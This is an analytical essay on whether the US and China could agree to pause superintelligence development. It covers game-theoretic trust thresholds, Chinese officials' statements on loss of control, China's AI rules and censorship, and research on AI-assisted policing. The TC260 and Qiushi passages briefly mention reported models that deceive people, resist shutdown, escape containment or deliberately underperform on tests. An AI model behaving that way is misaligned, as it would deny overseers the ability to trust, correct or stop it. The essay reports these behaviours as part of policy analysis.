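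Other writers prefer to make rivals less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not overpower them even if its AI made that possible. In the worked example, raising S from −4 back to 0 would lower the threshold from 86 to 67 percent. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making AI systems and infrastructure more resilient, so that neither side gains much by attacking. This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on projects staying vulnerable and treats some efforts to protect them as a provocation.

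### A state far behind the leaders

Russia could not win a race to superintelligence, so fear of a rival's lead gives it little reason to race. If Russia values racing against the leaders at only P = 0.2, and the other payoffs stay at R = 4, T = 3 and S = 0, its threshold is 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17 percent. Russia should therefore be easy to persuade to pause, but its pause would benefit other states little. China is more likely to be the follower that keeps racing in Roussel and colleagues' model, because it is close enough to overtake a leader that stops.

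Russia's fear matters more because of its nuclear weapons than because of its AI laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI industry might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models. Rendall and colleagues mention a less drastic but also dangerous response, in which a weaker nuclear power might let machines make launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

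States without nuclear weapons or leading laboratories have neither option, and are more likely to fear decline and dependence. Pakistan's warning at the United Nations that safety measures must not deny countries technology fits this fear. Such states may support a treaty that limits the leading AI states if it gives them access to the AI that remains legal.

### A ruler who fears a coup

A ruler who fears a coup more than a foreign power may see whoever runs the country's best AI as the main danger. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system strong enough to give a state power over other states would also give its controllers enormous power at home. Katzke and Futerman are worried about American democracy, but a dictator could also fear a general or company founder who held that power.

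Such a ruler might split the work between rival agencies, put relatives in charge and accept slower progress. If this danger lowers the value of racing by 0.5 whatever the other side does, then T = 2.5, P = 1.5, and the threshold falls from 67 to 50 percent. But AI could also replace soldiers and police who might refuse orders, and a ruler who wanted it for that purpose would value racing more. If T = 3.5 and P = 2.5, the threshold rises from 67 to 83 percent. Fear of a coup can raise or lower the threshold, depending on whether the ruler trusts the AI and its operators more than the army.

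### An elected leader before an election

If a leader agreed to a pause, any fall in share prices or charge of weakness would hurt them before the next election, while superintelligence may not arrive until after it. Wildeford and Delaney expect opponents to portray a deal with China as giving in to blackmail, but also say that fear of war could create pressure for one. Public opinion might also help a leader agree to a pause. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, and a similar Reuters/Ipsos poll. In these polls, 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. The results do not show how many would still support an American pause if China kept going.

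If pausing would lose a leader votes, both R and S fall. Subtracting 0.5 from each raises the threshold from 67 to 83 percent, and adding 0.5 to each lowers it to 50 percent. A leader's answer could therefore change with the polls even if their views of AI and China stayed the same.

Trump called pacing a "sick conspiracy" seven weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections and spoke more warmly about joint safety rules after them. The election may have contributed to the change, but he had also just met Xi. A leader who wanted the credit for a pause without its downsides might announce one before the vote and schedule it to begin afterwards. Beijing would have good reason to wait and see whether the pause began.

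## Whether fear of superintelligence would stop China's leaders from racing

China's leaders might stop on their own, without waiting for an American pause, if they were afraid enough of superintelligence. The best-known evidence that they might be that afraid comes from Elon Musk. In July 2023, in a live audio conversation on Twitter with two members of Congress, Musk said he had warned senior Chinese leaders that a superintelligence could take power from the Communist Party. "I think that resonated," he said, because no government wants to be "unseated by a digital superintelligence".

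Butts reports in *Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'* that Musk gave the warning during a three-day visit at the end of May, when he toured Tesla's Shanghai factory and met high-ranking officials. Musk named no official and reported no reply, so "resonated" is his impression of people who had good reason to be polite to a major foreign investor. The Chinese ministries' summaries of his meetings that week dealt with trade and electric cars.

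Musk also had interests at stake. Tesla depends on its Shanghai factory, and he called himself "kind of pro-China" in the same conversation. He wanted the United States to regulate AI and thought the biggest obstacle was the fear that Beijing would not join in. His story about worried Chinese leaders helped to counter that fear, though he may still have told it accurately. He also took China's new AI rules as a sign that the leaders were acting on the danger, which is doubtful. The Cyberspace Administration published its rules for generative AI that same week, but it had issued a draft in April, before his visit.

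The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made the same argument. OODA Loop's *China's AI balancing act* summarises a CNBC interview in which he said that AGI could weaken the Party's hold on China, and called the contest to build it a "suicide race". He goes further than Musk, arguing that neither government needs a treaty before it stops, because neither gains by letting its own companies build something that would take away its power. He thinks that once both had stopped at home, they would share an interest in stopping everyone else. He says they haven't stopped because their leaders don't yet understand the danger. That may be right, but it makes his claim hard to test, because he could say the same of any government that keeps building AI.

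### What would have to be true

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, sets out the familiar argument that America can't slow down because China won't. Musk and Tegmark deny the part about China. For fear of superintelligence to restrain China's leaders, six things have to be true:

1. The leaders put staying in power above their other goals.
2. A superintelligence that nobody controlled would end their rule.
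3. They believe this could happen soon enough to matter.
4. They doubt that they could control such a system.
5. They expect other countries to hold back too, or would stop even if others didn't.
6. They can make Chinese developers stop.

An argument with six steps can fail even if each step looks likely. If each step had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be only 26 percent. Even if the argument failed, China might not race, because its leaders could lack the chips or the interest.

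Few people would dispute that China's leaders care most about staying in power, since their own security minister ranks political security highest. But even leaders who cared only about power could choose to race, because the Party has promised its people prosperity and national strength, and letting the United States pull far ahead might put their own positions at risk.

The claim about uncontrolled superintelligence is true almost by definition, because the Party can't control a system that no human controls. But this is equally true of a system built in California, which weakens the case for China stopping alone. To use invented numbers, if American laboratories had a 20 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence and Chinese laboratories had an independent 10 percent chance, the total risk to the Party would be 28 percent. Shutting down every Chinese laboratory would lower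 it only to 20 percent. The further behind China is, the less its leaders can protect themselves by stopping their own companies, and the more they need the Americans to stop.

### What Chinese officials have said

The question with the most evidence is whether China's leaders believe in the danger. Chinese officials have warned about uncontrollable AI since at least 2023, and the warnings have become more specific and come from more senior officials.

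| Date | Speaker | Danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the United Nations | AI as a "runaway wild horse" | Risk warnings, testing and the ability to press a stop button |
| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, vice-premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee | "Reckless competition" among countries | International rules under the United Nations |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping, general secretary | Loss of control | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
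| November 2026 | Qing Yuan, in the Party journal *Qiushi* | AI that threatens human survival after an intelligence explosion | Safety technology, red lines and cooperation on easy subjects first |

Zhang and Ding came closest to the idea of a pause. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of such statements, quotes Zhang telling the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". A government can want that ability without intending to use it, but building it would at least make a pause easier. Ding told the World Economic Forum in Davos that continued reckless competition would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He was describing the race itself as the problem, as a government in an assurance game would. But he was speaking to foreign executives the day after Trump returned to office,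 when China had much to gain by sounding like the responsible power.

Xi's speech of 17 July 2026 carries more authority than any of the others. In that speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known reference to loss of control of AI in particular, although he had raised the danger in January at a Politburo study session on future technologies. Xi also spoke of "inherent" as well as "secondary" risks, which may mean he worries about flaws in the models themselves as well as what people do with them. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group notes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their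 remarks on AI, and that Xi gave it a prominent place.

But the phrase about loss of control took up only part of one sentence, and much of the speech was about growth. Xi called AI a "rare, historic opportunity", encouraged open source, and wanted "this fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability". Right after saying that humans must always control AI, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", Beijing's usual description of American chip controls.

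Arcesati doubts that the leaders share the worries of foreign safety researchers. In Chinese policy, "control" can mean political control, protection from hackers or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the Party's theory journal published an essay in which human control seemed to include preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. A leader could hold that view without ever thinking about an AI that prevents people from switching it off.

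In September 2026 TC260, China's main body for cybersecurity and AI standards, published a new version of its safety framework. MIRI quotes it as describing a "self-accelerating trend" in which models improve themselves, perhaps faster than people can anticipate or control. The framework also covers reports of models that deceive people, resist shutdown, break out of containment or deliberately do badly in tests. The experts who advise the Chinese state therefore know the arguments in technical detail. But TC260 ranks far below the Politburo, and standards bodies are expected to list possible risks, so the framework is weak evidence that China's leaders share these concerns.

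### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* printed the most alarming passage yet. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion (*zhineng baofa*) AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. The Chinese term is ambiguous, but it probably has its technical meaning here, since the passage mentions AI developing its own goals.

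Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, as reported in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). On a sceptical reading, the journal's article expresses the journal's own view, not a change in policy. The journal's article never proposes slowing down.

The rest of the article supports the sceptics. The passage comes after longer remarks on faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then recommends sharing safety tools, leaving industry room to experiment, helping poorer countries and drawing red lines. He suggests that governments build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Someone who expected an intelligence explosion within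 a few years would be unlikely to start there. But Qing Yuan also blames geopolitical rivalry for blocking work on harder subjects, including joint risk assessment, so the modest list may partly reflect what seemed achievable.

Some evidence also supports Sheehan's reading. The byline gives no post or institution, which makes the author's standing hard to judge, but the editors of the Party's theory journal must have printed a warning about human extinction deliberately. They then repeated the passage in full in Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an extract that the journal put online on 27 November. Officials who want stricter controls on AI can now quote a Party source.

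The Party's press had already published a scientist's explicit call to go slower. In January, *People's Daily* ran *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation about superintelligence between Peng Fei, a commentator at the newspaper, and Zeng Yi, who signed the 2023 pause letter. The English excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) include Zeng's view that it is "better to slow down a bit" and make AI safe than to seek quick success. China Daily added that the views were not necessarily its own, but editors evidently regard slowing down as a permissible opinion.

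### What MIRI's list leaves out

MIRI wants an international halt and compiled its memo to show American readers that China might cooperate. The quotations are useful, and MIRI has made the memo more careful. In July MIRI wrote that Xi had "warned that AI could escape human control". In the October version, MIRI removed this interpretation and only quoted Xi.

The memo still leaves out the half of Xi's speech that promotes AI, including the "fine steed" and the AI Plus programme for spreading AI through the economy. It quotes his call for human control but stops just before his complaint about national security. It also mixes leaders with scholars. Much of the strongest language comes from Zeng, Andrew Yao and Xiao Qian, who cannot commit the government to anything. Nothing in the memo shows a Chinese official asking any country to stop training more powerful models.

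Some of this evidence applies equally to the United States. It signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China in 2023, and President Joe Biden agreed with Xi in 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. American companies kept training larger models after both. If those two acts were not evidence that the United States was about to pause, they are not evidence that China was either.

### Whether the leaders think they could control it

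Leaders can take superintelligence seriously and still expect to master it. Chinese writers on AI like to compare it to a horse. Zhang spoke of a runaway wild horse and Xi of a fine steed, and Qing Yuan ends by urging people to ride AI well, calling it a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day. People who talk this way want to control AI better, and none of them suggests going without it. A September opinion piece in China Daily, *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026), makes the same point in its title.

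The Party's experience with the internet might also make it confident that it can control AI. In 2000 President Bill Clinton joked that trying to control the internet in China was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. The Party then built the most extensive censorship system in the world while the Chinese internet economy flourished. Its leaders could reasonably expect foreign warnings about AI to be wrong in the same way. The comparison may mislead them, because a superintelligence might act on its own to evade control, which the internet never did. But they may still rely on it, because people rely on analogies with their own successes.

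China's leaders may also be slow to hear bad news, because an engineer on a prestigious state-backed project would risk a good deal by reporting that nobody could control the resulting system.

On the other side, Qing Yuan wrote that models are already escaping human constraints, and TC260 listed ways they might do so. If Chinese officials accept these reports, they have less reason to be confident that they can control AI than they had with the internet. But most of the published examples come from American laboratories, so a Chinese official could conclude that American companies are careless and that Chinese ones need only be more disciplined.

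### Whether they would stop alone

Tegmark's claim that self-interest is enough amounts to saying that pausing alone is no worse than racing. Fear of losing control lowers the trust threshold but doesn't usually remove it. With the payoffs used earlier for a government that expects any race to end badly (R = 4, T = 1, P = 1, S = 0), the government still needs to think it 25 percent likely that its rival will pause. If Chinese leaders also thought they would lose the race anyway, pausing alone might cost them little. With S = 0.8, the threshold would fall to

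p* = (1 − 0.8) / ((4 − 1) + (1 − 0.8)) = 0.2 / 3.2 = about 6 percent.

Leaders in that position would need hardly any trust and would presumably press hard for a mutual pause. China's leaders haven't, at least in public. They may have kept quiet because they expected Trump to refuse, but a 6 percent threshold is so low that even a faint hope of his agreeing should have been enough for them to try. Their silence suggests either that they are less afraid than Tegmark thinks they should be, or that they think they would lose much more by pausing alone.

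Chinese officials and state media show little trust. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports on an editorial that called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook". Chinese specialists seem less hostile. Zhuang and Sheehan's *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026) finds that China's technology and policy circles have mostly been sceptical of a slowdown rather than rejecting it, much as Americans have. Sceptics might change their minds if they had a way to check what the other side was doing.

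### Whether Beijing could stop its own laboratories

The Party has shown that it can discipline technology companies. In November 2020 regulators halted Ant Group's stock market launch, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. Only a few Chinese companies build frontier models, and they all need chips, electricity and official goodwill.

Banning research is harder than stopping a share sale, because officials first have to recognise the research. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes Chinese laboratories using other names for work that an American would call recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human help. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that recorded what its AI agents did and fed the records back into training. The institute said the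 system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither organisation used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement.

Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything. Automated coding saves money whatever a company believes about AGI. But state-backed laboratories interpret the AI Plus programme creatively to justify research on AGI, so the policy that spreads AI to factories can also fund work that Xi might want to stop. A ban on superintelligence research in either China or the United States would need inspectors who understood the work they were inspecting.

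### What China is building

Most of what the Chinese state does in AI is meant to speed it up. In August 2025 the State Council set AI Plus targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Xi said in July 2026 that China's core "smart economy" industries were worth at least 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion. The government also funds technology that both ordinary and frontier AI need. The third phase of its chip investment fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, and a separate AI fund started in 2025 with 60 billion.

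These totals don't show how much the state spends on frontier models, a figure Beijing does not publish. The chip money would make sense even if nobody in China believed in superintelligence, because American export controls threaten ordinary industry too. In *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径*, a *People's Daily* article, the scholar Chen Zhimin (2026) writes that China will continue this push between 2026 and 2030. It will speed up breakthroughs in basic AI theory and core technology, develop chips, algorithms and cloud platforms together, and build more computing infrastructure powered by clean energy. Chen also repeats Xi's demand that AI remain under human control, and sees no conflict between that demand and faster development.

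In its new Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, China's government tells researchers to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Qian argues that the Chinese term can't just mean general-purpose AI here, because the plan lists general-purpose models separately. But AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary, and most of the government's targets for 2026 concern practical uses of AI. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is near and will change everything.

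Chinese companies have built very large models. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at 743 billion. Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking. Zhou also celebrates GLM-5.3's score of 84.5 on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, higher than the score of Anthropic's Mythos 5. All three companies let anyone download their models. A government that mainly feared losing control would probably not have allowed the release of a model that good at finding security flaws.

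Safety work is growing from a much smaller base. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, is the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad, and its leaders include Yao, Zeng and the policy scholar Xue Lan. It links existing universities and research institutes, mainly represents China in discussions with foreigners, and has no known power to stop a company's training run. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments that included testing their models for dangerous behaviour. Seven months later the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) an F for safety, while the best grade for an American company was a C+. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and grades harshly, and the grades are now old, but they suggest that the commitments had not yet changed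 much.

Lu says Chinese regulation still focuses on what companies do with AI and makes only modest demands on the underlying models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. If that happens, it will matter whether the tests cover models' ability to evade control or only their ability to help criminals and dissidents.

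### How Chinese laboratories talk about superintelligence

Chinese technology executives had talked mostly about useful products for years before September 2025, when Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, devoted a speech at the company's annual conference to superintelligence. Wu argues that AI will eventually improve itself beyond human ability by learning from contact with the physical world. ChinaTalk (2025) called the speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted the idea of superintelligence. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that Americans noticed because many of them had assumed that China cared only about practical uses of AI.

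By November 2026, other Chinese companies were speaking just as openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they expect AI to match people but have thought less about what happens when it surpasses them, which is the source of most of the fear.

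Many Chinese scientists also expect a slower route to human-level AI than Americans do. They think it will require robots that learn by acting in the world. Qian suspects this theory is attractive because China is short of chips and strong in manufacturing. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI at a session Xi chaired in April 2025, holds a version of it. Leaders who learned about AGI from Zheng might expect it to arrive gradually, through factories, and give little thought to a sudden leap inside a data centre.

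### Three readings of the leadership

The record fits three accounts of what China's leaders think. They may not expect superintelligence soon, and may treat loss of control as one risk among many. They may expect superintelligence soon and fear it. Or they may expect it soon and want to have it first, while talking about safety to slow the Americans down.

Invented numbers can illustrate how far the evidence should shift an analyst's view. Suppose an analyst starts by thinking there is a 60 percent chance that China's leaders don't expect superintelligence soon, a 20 percent chance that they fear it and a 20 percent chance that they want it first. The analyst thinks an article like Qing Yuan's had a 20, 60 and 30 percent chance of appearing under these three accounts, respectively. Taking the article into account changes their probabilities to 40, 40 and 20 percent. The analyst then considers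 the state's continued support for laboratories that work on self-improving AI, and thinks it had a 90, 40 and 90 percent chance under the same accounts. The result is 51, 23 and 26 percent, close to the starting point, because the article and the investment shift the estimate in opposite directions.

It still seems most likely that China's leaders don't expect superintelligence soon. That would explain why they spread AI through the economy, let companies give models away and put loss of control near the end of a speech about growth. This explanation fits 2026 less well than 2024, since Xi, TC260 and *Qiushi* all took up the subject within five months. Lu suggests that Chinese leaders saw the danger as distant while their own models lagged, and that as those models approach the frontier, the leaders have more reason to take it seriously, or at least to show foreigners that they do. Lu leaves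 open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic".

The leaders may also disagree. Ding could be alarmed while the officials who run industrial policy see only an economic opportunity, and Xi's speeches would then reflect both views.

### What would tell the readings apart

Some decisions would reveal more than further speeches.

| Decision | Superintelligence not expected soon | Expected and feared | Expected and wanted first |
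|---|---|---|---|
| Use of scarce chips | Spread across many companies and uses | Kept from the most dangerous research | Pooled in one or two protected projects |
| Self-improving AI | Treated as ordinary software work | Limited even inside laboratories | Funded heavily and hidden |
| Safety rules | Aimed at products the public uses | Include power to stop training runs | Aimed at theft and sabotage |
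| Proposed ban on superintelligence | Perhaps signed, because it costs little | Signed, with inspectors allowed in | Delayed, or signed without inspectors |

China's signature on a ban would be weak evidence that its leaders feared superintelligence. Leaders who thought it was science fiction could also sign, since they would be giving up nothing they believed they could build. They would probably object only when the ban began to limit the chips they wanted for ordinary AI. Admitting inspectors to large data centres would be much stronger evidence.

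Most of the evidence visible now suggests that China's leaders don't expect superintelligence soon. The lack of evidence for a secret project is only mildly reassuring, because such a project would be designed to stay hidden, and the Soviet germ weapons programme went unproven for years. But it would be hard to move tens of thousands of chips from commercial companies into a state facility without those companies knowing.

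If China's leaders have not made up their minds, trying to frighten them could backfire. Qian quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who was relieved in December 2025 that Beijing did not seem convinced that AGI was coming and would be transformative. He worried about what it might do if it became convinced late and had to catch up. Musk told Chinese officials that a superintelligence could overthrow their government, but an official who believed him might also have concluded that it could overthrow the American government, and seen that as a reason to race.

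## Whether concern for Party rule slows Chinese AI

China's leaders may not expect superintelligence soon, but people in China can already use AI to write a pamphlet or fake a video. Some advocates of a pause think this will make the Communist Party develop AI slowly. They argue that a party that censors speech and disciplines large companies will hold back a technology that could strengthen its critics, China's richest companies or foreign powers.

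The Party can deal with critics by censoring chatbots, which doesn't slow research. It can similarly punish companies that grow too independent and answer a foreign power's AI with better AI of its own. Concern for Party rule slows Chinese AI only if the Party expects these measures to fail, or if the measures themselves slow the laboratories.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave one of the clearest official accounts of these worries in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's first essay appeared. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, found no sign that the timing was coordinated, and Chen did not mention the American calls to slow down. The Chinese text of his article lists six risks.

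| Risk | Where the danger comes from | What is in danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Political security | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives, using deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts | China's political, institutional and ideological security |
| 2. Cyberattack | Countries and organisations that can find and exploit software flaws in bulk | China's critical information infrastructure |
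| 3. Spying and leaks | Foreign intelligence agencies, and careless Chinese users of foreign AI and open-source agents | State data, trade secrets and personal information |
| 4. Unequal development | Countries that use their lead in AI to restrict exports, control standards and keep their technology closed | Countries cut off from advanced technology |
| 5. Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, automated decisions and laws that lag behind | Public order, users' trust and legal responsibility |
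| 6. Warfare | Armed forces with better algorithms | Armed forces without them |

The first risk, that people will use AI against the Party, concerns Party rule most directly. Chen says they can use it to produce rumours cheaply and in bulk, and to wage "cognitive warfare" against China. The second, fourth and sixth risks are reasons to develop AI faster, since a country that fell behind would be easier to hack, blockade and defeat. Chen names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new era in hacking, though he doesn't accuse anyone of using them against China.

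Of Chen's six risks, only the fifth is mainly about AI going wrong without an enemy, and there Chen complains that laws and ethical rules haven't kept up. None of the six is an AI escaping human control. TC260's safety framework, which came out the next day, did call loss of human control a core risk, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

Chen also wants China to build more AI. He writes that AI "must be treated as a strategic industry" and fitted into the country's overall development (English version in Cowhig, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). He presents this as Xi's policy. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo to mobilise resources nationwide and rely on China's own technology, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). Chen's earlier article in *Qiushi*, published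 in April 2026, both warned that foreign forces were aiming at Party leadership and described competition in technology between the great powers as "close-quarters combat" (Chen, 2026).

Chen's remedies are mostly about supervision. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor risks and give early warning, and more research on chips and software. Chen also wants faster progress on laws that cover AI research and development as well as its use. Those laws could affect work inside the laboratories, depending on what they required, while the other measures would leave frontier research alone or help it.

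### How the warning became a fear of AI

Some foreign reports presented Chen's warning about hostile uses of AI as a fear of AI itself. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party rule* (2026) says that AI could end Party rule, though it later correctly mentions people with "nefarious motives". It also describes a deepfake of Xi causing turmoil, an example not found in Chen's passage on deepfakes. The headline of *China's Spy Chief* (Wong, 2026) presents AI as a threat to Party rule. A French commentary, *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026), attributes a "great fear" of AI to Xi based on a minister's article.

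The headlines have some basis, because Chen wrote in the heading for the first risk that AI affects the "political security environment". But the source of the danger matters for a pause. The Party's leaders would want less AI everywhere if the technology itself endangered the Party, but a halt in Chinese laboratories would not protect it from enemies who could use foreign models. Beijing has been concerned about hostile use since at least October 2023, when China's Global AI Governance Initiative opposed using an advantage in AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in another country's political system. Chinese companies have built much stronger models since then.

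The Party also worries about what chatbots may tell people when no enemy is involved. Woo's (2025) Wall Street Journal report, *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, describes officials' concern that a chatbot's answers could lead people to question Party rule. Most of the AI controls China has in operation address this problem.

### What a developer must do before release

China's main rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They forbid, among other things, content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, and any public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register. They don't apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size in private without registering it under these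 rules.

Even for public services, the Cyberspace Administration softened its first draft. The April 2023 draft would have required everything a model generated to be true and accurate, and given companies three months to retrain a model that produced banned content. The final rules call for companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and set no deadline for retraining.

TC260 turned the rules into tests in February 2024. Its document became the basis of a national standard that took effect in November 2025. By the 2024 figures, a company that wants to launch a chatbot has to do the following:

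1. Check the training data. Reviewers examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable.
2. Test the answers. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of a large sample of the model's answers must be acceptable.
3. Test the refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer.
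4. Register. The company sends its results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which reviews them and passes the application to the national office.

The limit on refusals prevents companies from making a chatbot that refuses all political questions, because the questions a model ought to answer include some about China's political system and history. The 31 risks include subversion, discrimination and unreliable medical advice. TC260's document also urges companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but none of the required tests covers deception or self-copying.

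Officials have added to these rules since 2025. Since September of that year, companies have had to label AI-generated content with visible marks and hidden ones that help to trace it. *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (Zou, 2026) describes two later changes. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the maximum fines for failing to protect networks to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for a company and 1 million yuan for a responsible individual. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court told judges how to assign blame for harm done by AI, including the use of someone's face or voice without consent.

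The amended law's article on AI first promises state support for basic research, algorithms and computing infrastructure, then turns to ethics and safety. Zou, a law professor in Beijing, argues that it treats AI neither as a danger to wall off nor as an industry to exempt from supervision. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary on Xi's July speech, similarly says that making AI controllable does not mean shackling its development.

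### Evidence of delay and lost ability

The clearest delay came at the start, with Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot. Baidu presented it on 16 March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, after officials had approved it. ChatGPT had been public for nine months by then. The approval process postponed Ernie Bot's full release by up to five and a half months, but Baidu kept working on the model while it waited and announced a stronger version in October.

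Registration then became routine. The Cyberspace Administration registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. By Chen's count, more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026. The review is also unlikely to delay the best models for long. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the American frontier when Moonshot published its weights. If a review had delayed the model by more than 64 days, Moonshot would have finished it before any American company released an equally capable one.

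The controls do change what people can read. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, notes in *China's Global AI Firewall* that its tests have repeatedly found that Chinese models suppress politically sensitive speech. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that authorities removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in about three months. But a model can refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests and still be good at mathematics. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors, and found that the model's reasoning scores barely changed. If censorship had badly damaged the model, removing it should have helped more. This test doesn't measure how filtering the original training data affected the model's abilities, and there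 is little good evidence on that.

Compliance does take up engineers' time, and according to Semafor, some officials fear that too much regulation would leave China a second-tier power in AI. But censorship also helps Chinese developers. Because Beijing blocks Western chatbots, companies such as Baidu and Moonshot don't have to compete with ChatGPT for most Chinese users, and they can spend the revenue from those users on research.

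Worry about jobs may be a stronger reason for caution than worry about speech. An article in Lawfare argues that China's rulers depend on rising living standards for their legitimacy, and that automation could threaten both jobs and social stability. Chinese local governments seem to take complaints seriously. In field experiments, they answered 36 percent of queries, compared with 22 percent in the United States. A city that feared protests by taxi drivers might limit driverless cars, but it would have no reason to stop a company from training a larger model.

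### How AI can strengthen Party rule

AI can also help the Party stay in power. The Belfer Center essay *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, from about 2020, calls AI "mission critical" for a party trying to govern 1.4 billion people. The essay openly urges America to win the race, so its authors had reason to stress Beijing's determination. Economists have since found better evidence that AI can help the Party keep power.

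In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied facial recognition in China. They matched reports of local unrest with purchases by public security agencies, and then with the software the agencies' suppliers went on to produce. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts between 2013 and 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

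After unrest, local agencies bought more facial-recognition AI, mostly in the following quarter, and more of the high-resolution cameras it needs. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. However, Beraja and colleagues found similar results when they looked separately at unrest they could predict from the weather, which affects whether people gather outside but has no obvious connection with police budgets.

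It is harder to tell whether the technology reduces unrest, because police buy most of it where they expect unrest. Beraja and colleagues compared how places reacted to weather that usually makes unrest more likely. Such weather led to less unrest where public security agencies had already built up more AI. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, which suggests that its use in policing mattered.

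The suppliers benefited too. Two years after its first contract with a public security agency in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products (48.6 percent more) than it otherwise would have, including some for commercial customers. Companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that firms without contracts were harmed.

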